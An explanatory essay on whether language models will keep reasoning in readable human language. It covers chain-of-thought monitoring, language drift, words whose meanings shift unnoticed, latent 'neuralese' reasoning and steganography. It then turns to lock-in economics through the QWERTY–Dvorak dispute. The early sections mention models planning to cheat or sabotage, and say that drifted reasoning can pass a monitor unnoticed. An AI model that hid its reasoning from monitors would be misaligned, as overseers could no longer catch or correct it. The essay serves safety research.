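# Lock-in to natural language as a barrier to opaque reasoning in language models

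## Why models reason in human language, and three ways they could stop

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people wrote. The most capable models write out their reasoning on hard problems, often at great length, before they answer. For now, people can usually read that reasoning. Safety researchers rely on this because a model that is about to cheat on a test or sabotage a file often writes down its plan first. But in the training that made models good at reasoning, developers reward correct answers and mostly ignore how the reasoning is worded.

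Lock-in to natural language is the idea that models will still reason in readable words, because so much of what they learn from and must produce is in human language that the losses from abandoning it would outweigh the gains. If the idea is right, readable reasoning could survive far heavier training than models get today, but otherwise it may not last.

### How the parts of training fit together

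Training begins with pretraining. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) describes how researchers start with a network whose parameters, or internal settings, have random values, and feed it vast amounts of text from the internet. The network predicts each word from the words before it, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network can continue almost any text as a person might. The training text includes textbook solutions, proofs, tutorials and forum arguments, so a pretrained model has already learned what written step-by-step reasoning looks like.

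In 2022 researchers found that language models do better on simple logic and mathematics when they are shown some written-out reasoning or just asked to think step by step. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) calls this a "prompting hack". The text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

Adding 478 and 326 shows why writing out the steps helps a model. The sum is 804, and a model writes from left to right, so if it answers at once, it must produce the 8 first. The hundreds digits, 4 and 3, add up to 7. The first digit is 8 because the tens column (7 and 2) carries, and the tens column carries only because the units column does. The model therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. If it writes the steps down, each one is trivial: 8 + 6 = 14, write 4 and carry 1; 7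 + 2 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Any current model can add three-digit numbers without writing the steps, but with twenty digits the chain of carries is longer and the model still has only the same amount of computation available before the first digit.

That limit comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer sends each word through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only upwards. To bring a late result back to the bottom for more work, the model has to write something down and then read it. This is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory. The stack is also not very deep. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post for the research group Aether, Rauno Arike counts 94 layers in one large open model. Each layer has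 about five operations that must happen one after another, which makes about 470 before the next piece of text comes out.

Theoretical results support the same conclusion. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, whose work Quanta Magazine describes, proved that a transformer that must answer immediately can only solve problems within a certain class, which probably excludes even solving linear equations. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, but only if the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the size of the problem. A transformer therefore has to write out steps for hard enough tasks, but the proofs don't require those steps to be in English.

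The last ingredient is reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the turning point to mid-2023, when he recalls the first results showing that such training could scale, "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". OpenAI's o1 followed in 2024 as the first reasoning model, a type of model that writes a long chain of thought without being asked.

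In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A checker looks only at the final result and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then makes whatever the model wrote in successful attempts more likely, and whatever it wrote in failed ones less likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that this procedure maximises in a form equivalent to

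$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

where *x* is the problem, *y* the right answer, *z* a chain of thought and π the model's probabilities. The chain of thought appears only inside the sum. It counts for exactly as much as it raises the chance of the right answer, and no term measures whether anyone could read it.

Suppose a model can solve some type of problem by reasoning in plain English, which leads to the right answer 80% of the time, or in a clipped private shorthand, which does so 85% of the time. Outcome-based training will then tend to shift the model towards the shorthand, even if nobody intended that. If both succeed 80% of the time, the reward favours neither, and the wording can drift. Either change is slowed, however, because a model learns only from the attempts it makes. Just after pretraining, it writes English nearly every time, so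 English earns nearly all the early rewards, and training can't reinforce a shorthand that the model never tries.

Supervised training, by contrast, teaches the model to reproduce complete examples, including their reasoning, and counts every departure from an example's wording as error. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training keeps a model within a fixed distance of human language, while outcome rewards alone set no such limit. Because the proof covers only what the reward permits, experiments are needed to show how far a real model departs from human language.

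Training can influence a model's reasoning even without rewarding it directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to please readers can also shape the reasoning before it. They also warn that a length penalty can lead a model to leave out important steps.

### Three departures from readable reasoning

According to what Korbak and colleagues call the externalized reasoning property, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and humans can understand it by default. The architecture forces the model to write its reasoning down but doesn't require the text to be readable. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability to a "natural language prior" from pretraining, and they grant that a model could in principle use its words with completely different meanings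 that no one could decode.

Readable reasoning can therefore fail in more than one way, and people often discuss the ways as if they were one.

One way models could stop reasoning in human language is by drifting into an unreadable dialect. The model keeps using the same vocabulary of word fragments, but its text becomes less like anything a person would write. In mild cases this is only jargon. Sullivan and Koller give the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in ordinary English is "Only owners can merge". In an extreme case they quote from the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, the phrase "Ear illusions" appears alone between bits of punctuation and a remark about final code. Readers of such text can at least tell that they are missing some of its meaning.

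Words can also stay readable while their meaning shifts. Sullivan and Koller trained a small model on school arithmetic problems, rewarding only outcomes. In one solution, the model mixes up the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, which the problem never states. "The cost of the dog" is ordinary English, but here it no longer refers to what it should. A single mix-up could be a weak model's mistake, but if the model consistently uses the wrong label and still gets the right answers, the label's meaning has changed. Sullivan and Koller also give a reason this might happen in frontier models. On a problem that people usually get wrong, the reasoning a person would write leads to a wrong answer. If a model keeps writing that kind of reasoning but answers correctly, it must be using the words differently from how we do. This is worse for an overseer than gibberish, because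 a person or program checking the text may find nothing odd in it.

Language drift means movement away from ordinary usage, in form or meaning, so it covers both the dialect and the shifted words. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a post, uses a slightly different category, "encoded reasoning", which includes any chain of thought that a monitor cannot decode, as well as steganography, where a message is hidden inside innocent-looking text. Meanings can shift without any hiding, simply because nothing in the reward tied the words to their old use.

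The last way models could stop reasoning in human language is latent reasoning, also known as neuralese, in which a model reasons over multiple steps in its internal numbers without turning them into text. This could carry much more information from one step to the next. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments conveys at most about 17 bits each time it picks one, roughly the content of a single internal number. Its internal state holds thousands of such numbers, but very little of that information passes directly to the next step. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the loss to the detail a photograph loses when it is digitised. Arike notes that the discarded detail may be unnecessary, but still finds it strange that the best language for such a machine should be one made of "mouth noises".

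Every transformer does some computation without words between one word and the next, so how much of it counts as latent reasoning depends partly on the definition. Arike reserves "neuralese" for long opaque chains, and draws the line at 10,000 successive heavy operations without a readable step in between, about twenty times what a current model can fit into one pass. That definition leaves out models that simply come to need fewer written steps, which is already happening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought as their pretraining improves, that is, as they get better at predicting text. The pretraining that gives models their habit of using words therefore also reduces how often they need them. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026),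 the hardest mathematics problems that a model could solve with no written working went from those that take a strong student about 6 minutes to those that take about 40, the latter with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A tendency to stay in human language would guard against some of these changes better than others. Long latent reasoning requires somebody to deliberately build a different architecture or retrain an existing model, which is expensive. A dialect can develop without any such decision, one abbreviation at a time, and each abbreviation can be useful immediately. Shifted meaning requires even less change, because the vocabulary and grammar stay as pretraining left them and only what the words refer to changes. A strong tendency to produce text that looks like English might therefore prevent latent reasoning for years and slow the development of a dialect, but do nothing to stop words from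 changing their meaning.

### The case for a "sweet spot", and the warning against relying on it

The fullest statement of the lock-in claim is in Arike's post, under the heading "The natural language sweet spot". Arike credits the idea to James Chua, a researcher who described being "relatively optimistic" that chains of thought would not degenerate into neuralese, in a forum comment that appears in *All of James Chua's Comments + Replies*. The claim is that natural language is a strong local optimum for a model to think in, meaning that any small change would make its thinking worse, even if a very different way of thinking would be better. Three things keep the model at this optimum.

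One reason models reason in human language is that their training data, both internet text and synthetic data generated with existing models, is in human language. Multi-step reasoning in this data is written in words, so the data helps a model more if it also reasons in words. No comparable dataset of latent, wordless reasoning exists, so a developer who wanted a model to be good at it before reinforcement learning would have nothing to pretrain it on.

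Arike accepts that thinking in words may be somewhat less efficient each time a model runs. But retraining a model already trained to think in words so that it thinks in continuous numbers might cost more than the saving is worth.

The required outputs are the part of the argument I find hardest to get around.

 

A useful model has to produce essays, emails and code that people can read. If its inner concepts are far from human ones, it has to translate them every time it produces such output. If they are close to human ones, translation takes little work, but the model also gains less from thinking without words, since words would have expressed its thoughts nearly as well. Either way, the advantage of reasoning outside natural language shrinks. It disappears only if human concepts are about as good as any for intelligent thought, which Arike leaves open.

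The design of transformers also makes it harder to move away from reasoning in natural language. During pretraining, a transformer can process every word of a passage at once, because the whole passage already exists. A network that passes its internal state from one word to the next must process words one at a time, so it loses much of the speed that made very large models affordable. When Arike wrote in 2025, no model of that kind had worked at scale.

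The sweet-spot argument has little bearing on language drift. Arike says that drift towards "alien dialects" under reinforcement learning would remain a concern even if the argument held, and sets it aside as something other than neuralese. The argument's three supports are also weaker against drift. A dialect runs on the existing architecture, requires no retraining project, and is compatible with clean final answers, since a model can reason in a dialect and still write its answer in ordinary English. Synthetic data may not prevent drift either, because it holds a model to ordinary English only as long as the models that wrote it used ordinary English. If their reasoning has drifted, the next model learns the drift as normal.

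Korbak and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, warn about this weaker side. In the older method, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, almost all the training pressure on a model came from data that people had either written or judged. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the pressure no longer comes from such data. If developers scale it up significantly, they write, training "might no longer incentivise legibility", meaning how well an outside reader can follow the chain of thought. They list new architectures that reason without words as a separate danger.

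Their evidence for drift was thin in 2025. They cite two earlier studies. According to Sullivan and Koller, one found that small networks of an older type shifted the meanings of words while playing communication games with each other, and the other found that models learned to repeat a single word to satisfy an automatic judge of sentiment. Neither case closely resembles a large transformer solving mathematics problems. The proposed mechanism is more persuasive than these precedents, and one of its conditions is increasingly being met, because models now get far more training after pretraining, which could change the habits they learned there. By Arike's account, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, while xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two had become equal.

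The two positions are closer than they look. Korbak and colleagues accept that pretraining gives models a strong inclination towards natural language, but doubt that it will last. Arike lists seven arguments against a move to neuralese and six for it, and reaches no confident view. A prediction market at the time put the chance that the first transformative AI systems would think mainly in text at 47%, and Arike is only slightly more optimistic about today's architecture. Neither settles how strong the inclination is, or which of the departures from natural language it works against.

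### Borrowing from the economics of standards

Economists have studied a similar question about why people stay with a technical standard when a better one may be available. Lock-in is the state in which a standard persists because no user would benefit from switching alone, even though everyone might gain if they all switched together. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists still argue over whether it is a good one. The installed base is the people, equipment and skills already committed to a standard, such as the typists who know a layout and the machines built for it. A switching cost is what someone must spend or lose to move to another standard. A network effect is the rise in a standard's value to each user as more people use it, as when a telephone becomes more useful with every new subscriber.

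Each term has a plausible counterpart here. The installed base would be existing human text, the skills models learn from it in pretraining, and the people and monitoring programs that read chains of thought. The switching costs would be retraining, slower pretraining and the work of translating alien concepts. There is also something like a network effect, because reasoning in ordinary English can train another company's model, feed a monitor that someone else built, or help a customer find out why a prompt failed. Reasoning in a private code is much less useful for any of these purposes.

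Neither Arike nor Chua nor Korbak and colleagues frame the issue this way. A local optimum concerns one learner and the small changes available to it, whereas lock-in to a standard usually involves many users, each of whom would switch if the others did. The comparison with technical standards therefore needs testing. It gains support if chains of thought stay readable under heavy outcome-based training without any effort to keep them readable, and loses support if they drift away from readable language as soon as this helps a model reach the right answer.

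## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over whether it proves lock-in

Most English keyboards have the letters Q, W, E, R, T and Y at the top left, in an order that dates from a typewriter of the 1870s. Since the 1980s economists have disagreed about why it has lasted. If people have kept a poor layout for over a century while a much better one was available, the keyboard shows that people can stay with an established standard despite strong reasons to leave it. But it is just an old design that works well enough if nothing much better was ever available.

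### David's account of how QWERTY won

The economic historian Paul David introduced the keyboard to economics in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He used it to illustrate path dependence, which means that a present outcome depends on the order of past events, including small or accidental ones. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, called David's short article a "paradigm case" for the idea.

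Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal typebar upwards, and the letter on its end struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see it. If the typist struck two keys in quick succession, their bars could clash and jam. Every later stroke then printed the same letter, and the typist found out only by stopping to look. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and spent years rearranging them to reduce the clashes. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons acquired the manufacturing rights, and its mechanics finished the layout within a few months.

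The machine cost $125 and came out during a depression. It sold slowly, and by 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other inventors were building typewriters with no typebars to jam, such as the Hammond and the Blickensderfer. These had a layout called the Ideal, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

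David's explanation starts with touch typing, which began on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. He argues that once typists had memorized a layout, three conditions together locked in QWERTY.

He calls one of them technical interrelatedness. A typewriter and a typist's training are useful only if they are for the same layout. An office in the 1890s therefore wanted the keyboard that most available typists knew, and a person about to train wanted the keyboard that most offices had.

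This pairing leads to economies of scale, by which David means savings across the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools, beyond any savings inside a factory. Each new QWERTY machine made QWERTY training a little more valuable, and each newly trained typist made QWERTY machines a little more useful, so the system became cheaper for its users as it grew.

The remaining condition is the quasi-irreversibility of investment. A typist who has spent months learning a layout can't recover that time by selling the skill or exchanging it for another. Manufacturers could switch more easily, because better engineering had made it cheap to build a machine with any layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, manufacturers with other keyboards switched to it to gain those typists as potential users.

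Chance matters mainly at the beginning. David compares the process to drawing coloured balls at random from an urn, where each ball is put back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely next time. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, drawing red first raises the chance of red from a half to two thirds, but the thousandth draw hardly changes the odds. In a version where the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough, almost all the balls end up the same colour, but nobody can tell beforehand which colour it will be. QWERTY's association with Remington gave it only a small lead, but David thinks this may have been enough once people began to expect QWERTY to win.

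This explains why one layout took the market, but it doesn't show that the layout was bad. David made that claim separately, writing that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence was a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, designed with William Dealey in the early 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within the first ten days of full-time work. He granted that one case can't show how much of the world works this way, but this one looked clear-cut, since almost nobody had switched despite the quick return.

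### Arthur's model, and what it takes to produce a mistake

David drew on the work of the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that such a process can trap a market even when everyone in it chooses sensibly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out a model that has become a standard reference, with over 13,000 citations according to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. People arrive at a market one at a time, in random order, and each chooses between two technologies, A and B, for good. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each also gets more value from a technology that many others have already adopted. A person who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

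$$a + s\,n_A > b + s\,n_B,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n_A-n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the values this person places on A and B by themselves, *n* is the number of earlier adopters of each, and *s* is the value each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose, for example, that the people who prefer B value it at 10 and A at 8, and that each earlier adopter of a standard adds 0.1 to its value. The threshold is then a lead of (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20 adopters. These people choose B while A's lead is below 20 and are indifferent when it is exactly 20. Above 20, they choose A even though they like it less. Everyone else chooses A too, so its lead can only grow.

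Suppose also that the other half of the population has the opposite tastes, so that B takes over if it gets more than 20 ahead. Until A or B takes over, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, the market is certain to lock in to one technology eventually. With these numbers, lock-in takes 441 arrivals on average if indifferent people follow their own taste. A and B start with equal chances, but if A happens to get seven ahead, its chance of winning rises to two in three, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either standard.

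Afterwards the result is hard to undo. When A leads by 50, people who prefer B get 13 from A and would get 10 from B, counting only A's extra adopters. A subsidy of less than 3 for choosing B therefore changes nobody's choice, and each further adopter of A raises the necessary subsidy by 0.1. Arthur concluded that governments can't easily reverse lock-in with ordinary taxes or subsidies. A new rival with no adopters faces the same obstacle. It wins the next customer only if its own advantage over A exceeds 0.1 times A's lead. That advantage has to be more than 5 if A leads by 50, and more than 100 if A leads by 1,000, which is ten times the most anyone thought either original standard was worth by itself.

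These numbers produce lock-in but not a mistake, because half the people would have preferred B, but the other half would have been just as disappointed if B had won. Arthur used different payoffs to show how a market might settle on something worse for everybody. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reproduce them in *Path Dependence*. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. They are worth the same at 30 adoptions, and at 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 and B is worth 34. The first person takes A because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better for the next person, so nobody ever adopts B, and a hundred people end up with 20 each when they could have had 34.

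The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, David's and Arthur's most persistent critics, object that such examples omit most of the ways people avoid this outcome. A company that owned B could sell it cheaply to the first customers and make the money back later. People who knew the payoffs and expected a hundred users would choose B from the start. The example also requires B to gain three times as much from each new user as A does, but a network effect would usually help two rival standards about equally.

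Arthur had made some of these simplifications openly. To keep the analysis simple, an early version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) ruled out strategic pricing and let each person's payoff depend only on earlier choices. Foresight doesn't always prevent lock-in, either. If everyone expects A to win, even someone who prefers B has a reason to choose A before it has any lead, and Arthur found that such expectations can make lock-in more likely. The model proves that sensible people can end up with the worse of two technologies. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the keyboard was the most popular evidence.

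### The tests of Dvorak's keyboard

For *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis went back to the original studies. The Navy's own library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives couldn't produce the Navy's report, so they got a copy from an organisation called Dvorak International. They suspected that many people who cited the report had never read it. They later retold their findings in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason.

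In the 1944 tests, the Navy retrained 14 typists on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at an average of 32 words per minute and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. For comparison, the Navy gave further QWERTY training to 18 other typists, who began at 29 words per minute and gained 28%.

The contrast between 75% and 28% is much less reliable than it looks. The anonymous report doesn't explain how the typists were chosen. The Dvorak group had dexterity scores well above average but typed more slowly than the Navy's standard of competence, so they probably had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. The report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group and doesn't mention whether their machines were newly overhauled too.

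They also measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of these typists had net scores of zero at the start. Any improvement during the first four tests therefore raised the QWERTY group's supposed starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated from the report's footnotes that averaging the first four tests cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Averaging the last four reduced it further, by an amount they couldn't determine.

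According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak himself ran the tests. Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard and was then a lieutenant commander and the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies. The foreword mentions two earlier experiments but dismisses them as not "truly fair tests". Dvorak's studies of beginners in the 1930s are no better, since he compared students of different ages at different schools who took different tests.

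In the mid-1950s the US government considered moving its typists to Dvorak, and the General Services Administration commissioned a new study from Strong. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. He then matched them with ten equally skilled QWERTY typists and gave each group more training on its own layout. The QWERTY typists improved faster. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate. Strong concluded in 1956 that retraining would never pay for itself, and advised the government to give its typists more practice on QWERTY instead.

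Strong's study is better than the Navy's because he matched the groups for skill. But it included only twenty typists, and Strong had spoken out against new keyboard designs before he ran it. It is also most informative about typists who already know QWERTY, the group the government needed to know about. A school choosing a layout for beginners would want a comparison between people who hadn't already learned one, and Dvorak's flawed studies are a poor substitute for that.

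Two later tests, neither with a comparison group, found similar retraining times. Six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster after 104 hours on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had recovered up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Even with the Western Electric result, which is more favourable to Dvorak, an employer who gave up 104 hours of a typist's work for a 2.6% gain in speed would need 4,000 hours of typing to make up the lost time, or about two years of full-time work. The true figure may be higher, because Strong found that experienced QWERTY typists also get faster with extra training.

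Ergonomic researchers can estimate the speed of a layout from the hand and finger movements it requires, without timing typists. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, these estimates differ by only a few percentage points between Dvorak and QWERTY. One reason is that the two layouts have different strengths. Alternating hands speeds up typing, because one hand can get into position while the other strikes a key. Shipman, a supporter of Dvorak, points out that its vowels are on the left and the main consonants on the right, so the hands alternate in most syllables. But English also has many consonant pairs, such as *th* and *nd*, that Dvorak typists type with the right hand alone. Galbraith and Kay found that four of the five most common three-letter sequences alternate between hands on QWERTY. They also cite a calculation based on Fitts's law, a formula for how long people take to move to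 a target, in which Dvorak is slightly faster. All of these estimates are far below the 20–40% gain that Apple was advertising when David wrote.

Dvorak could be more comfortable than QWERTY without being much faster. *Learning Curve Analysis for Alternative Keyboards* reports that research has found ergonomic benefits in alternative keyboards, a category that includes split and contoured boards as well as new layouts. It adds that people may avoid these keyboards because they expect to need a long time to learn them. But David claimed that employers could have earned back the cost of retraining typists in ten days, and nothing in the later tests supports that.

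### Three degrees of path dependence

If Dvorak really is a few percent better, whether keeping QWERTY is a mistake depends on the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis's most useful contribution to this question was to divide path dependence into three degrees, a division they published in 1995 and restated in 1998. As an example, a standard might be worth 10 to each user by itself, plus 0.1 for each of its 500 users, for a total of 60 per user.

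In first-degree path dependence, past events determine which standard people use, but people lose nothing by it. This would be true if the rival were also worth 10 by itself. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of someone who once happened to part their hair on the left and has done so ever since.

In second-degree path dependence, people make a reasonable choice with the information they have and later discover that another would have been better, but switching is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the rival turns out to be worth 15 by itself, so that if all 500 users moved together, each would go from 60 to 65. If each would lose 8 by having to relearn, they are right to stay, even though they would be better off if they had started with the rival.

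Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error in which people fail to reach a better outcome that would have been worth the effort and expense. If relearning subtracts only 2 from each person's benefit, everyone could end up 3 better off by switching together. But a person who switches alone drops from 60 to about 15, so nobody goes first. Failing to switch counts as this kind of error only if switching together would still be worthwhile after subtracting the effort and expense of organising it.

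Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder degrees are common. They use "lock-in" only for an inferior outcome that people could escape without high switching costs. In the broader sense, a standard is locked in if nobody gains by switching alone, so a good standard can be locked in too. Part of the QWERTY dispute comes from this difference, because two economists can agree that typists are stuck with a layout and still disagree about whether they are locked in.

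The ten-day payback makes David's case clearly one of third-degree lock-in, but also a poor example of a coordination problem. If retraining paid for itself that quickly, a large employer could have switched without waiting for anyone else, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that it would have earned back the cost at least 23 times in the first year. They add that converting a typewriter cost only $5 in the 1930s.

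David argued that employers did nothing because few businesses want to pay for a skill that a typist can take to another job. That problem discourages many kinds of training, but it hardly applies here. An employer who recovers the cost of training in ten days loses little if the typist leaves after a year, and few other offices had Dvorak machines on which the typist could use the new skill. Galbraith and Kay report that the Navy tried to act on its results by ordering several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order.

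Without the Navy's figure, QWERTY is at most a case of second-degree path dependence. When retraining takes around 100 hours and the gain is a few percent, an experienced typist can reasonably stay with QWERTY.

### David's reply

David (1999) argued in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the critics had missed the point, because the importance of path dependence had never depended on whether QWERTY was inefficient. He didn't try to defend the Navy's tests. A market can have several stable outcomes that are equally good, or that no one can rank, and the order of events can still determine which one it reaches. Driving on the left or the right is an example. David is right, and for the same reason a bad study of typists can't refute his three conditions.

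David's argument about the burden of proof is less convincing. Economists usually expect competition to select efficient products, but their own theory doesn't guarantee this where network effects or learned habits favour whichever product is already ahead. He therefore wanted those who believe that everything turned out for the best to prove it. He also thought it circular to argue that Dvorak can't be better because firms would otherwise have adopted it. That argument assumes that markets correct their mistakes, which is the question in dispute.

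The charge of circularity weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's argument from the inaction of large employers. It doesn't affect Strong's measurements or those from Western Electric, which didn't depend on any assumption about markets. Anyone who claims that QWERTY is the best possible keyboard needs evidence, as does anyone who uses it as an example of a bad standard that survived.

David also objected to comparing the layouts only as they perform today. He argued that a fair calculation of QWERTY's cost would add up its effects over the whole period, on manual typewriters from different eras as well as on computers, and include what people spent on making its faults more bearable. This demand is reasonable, and it means that modern tests can't prove the historical cost was zero. But he gave no such total, so a large hidden cost remains only a possibility.

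### Whether QWERTY would win again

Other critics have questioned whether QWERTY owed its early success to chance. Popular histories give much of the credit to Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who won a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 on a Remington, supposedly as the world's only touch typist. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests and several other fast touch typists. When McGurrin won in New York that August with 95.8 words per minute, May Orr managed 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different keyboard. QWERTY had competition, but these contests can't show which layout was better, because the typists and the mechanisms differed too.

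The economist Neil Kay went further in 2013 and argued that QWERTY would win any rerun of history. The typebars of the early Remingtons hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist struck them in succession. With 26 letters and only about 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. According to Kay, Sholes put letters side by side if they rarely occur together in English. On one later Remington, the neighbouring letters ran Q A Z S X D C F V G B H N J M K, and it is hard to think of many English words that contain two adjacent letters from that list in succession.

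Kay tested this on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. Galbraith and Kay report that with Sholes's layout, only 146 pairs of successive letters would have used neighbouring typebars, about one in every thousand words. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, there would have been 2,358, about one in every sixty words. Alphabetical order would have produced even more. Not every such pair would have caused a jam, but a typist in the 1870s would have had much more trouble with Dvorak's keyboard than with Sholes's.

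Kay's count is good evidence that QWERTY was deliberately and successfully engineered, but weaker evidence that it had to win. Arthur published a comment on Kay's paper in the same year, and Galbraith and Kay cite him for the view that the keyboard has become part of a proxy war over the government's role in the economy. David had already given a more specific reply in his original article, where he pointed out that machines without typebars didn't need QWERTY. If one of those had sold better in the 1880s, touch typists might have learned the Ideal layout instead. Galbraith and Kay accept that some other arrangements, such as one with V and J exchanged, could have avoided jams about as well. They argue that Sholes chose among these with hand alternation in mind, since none of the ten exchanges they tried beat QWERTY on that measure.

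They also accept that the advantage was temporary. It lasted about 25 years, until typewriters with a different mechanism and visible print replaced the old design. The new machines could still jam, but which bars were neighbours mattered less. QWERTY stayed on them anyway, and later on electric typewriters and computers. Kay's argument can thus explain why the layout did well at the start, but not why it lasted so long afterwards.

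Galbraith and Kay reject path dependence for this later period too, because anyone can now change the layout of a computer keyboard with software and hardly anyone does. But software removes only the cost of changing the machine. In David's account, that cost was already falling in the 1890s, and QWERTY persisted because of the cost of retraining typists, which a software setting does not reduce. It is harder to explain why beginners, who have nothing to unlearn, also use QWERTY. They may do so because Dvorak offers them little, or because nearly every other keyboard they will use has QWERTY. The fact that few people switch is compatible with both explanations.

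In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan reported laboratory experiments on how likely people in a market are to go on using an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post on the keyboard's history, they found no case of this happening and concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Their result counts against the idea that groups easily become stuck because nobody will move first. It has less bearing on typists, whose difficulty is partly that they have practised one layout for years, because an experiment can't reproduce a habit that old.

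### How severe a test Dvorak was

No one in the dispute denies that QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years, well beyond the machine that Sholes designed it for. David's three conditions remain a plausible explanation. However, the evidence doesn't show that keeping QWERTY has seriously disadvantaged anyone. The best estimates of Dvorak's speed advantage are a few percent or nothing, and the one study that found a very large advantage is unreliable.

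In Arthur's model, a standard with a long lead easily defeats a slightly better rival but loses to a sufficiently good one. To learn how much a real standard can withstand, one would have to see it compete with a much better rival. If the Navy's figures had been right, Dvorak would have been such a rival, and QWERTY's survival would have been strong evidence that lock-in can be powerful. As things stand, QWERTY's survival shows that people keep a familiar standard when the alternative offers little and takes about a hundred hours to learn. It can't show that any standard, including the human language in which models reason, would survive against something much better.

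## Four standards that were displaced, and what made it possible

Established standards are sometimes replaced. In 1886 railway companies in the southern United States changed the width of 13,000 miles of track in two days, and in 1967 Sweden switched the side of the road it drove on early one Sunday. Other changes were far slower. Europeans took about three centuries to replace Roman numerals and the counting board with the digits 0 to 9, and American power companies took decades to replace direct current with alternating current. Arthur's model of lock-in assumes that people choose one at a time, that their choices are permanent, and that nothing connects the rival standards. At least one of these assumptions failed in each of the four cases.

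### Staying too long and leaving too early

Suppose two railways share an old standard, and each earns 10 from it. If both switched to a new one, each would earn 13. A railway that switched alone would earn 6, because it could no longer exchange traffic with the other, and the one left behind would earn 7. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that such a group will switch if everyone knows what everyone else would earn from each outcome. The first railway can switch safely because it knows that the second would then earn 13 by following and only 7 by staying.

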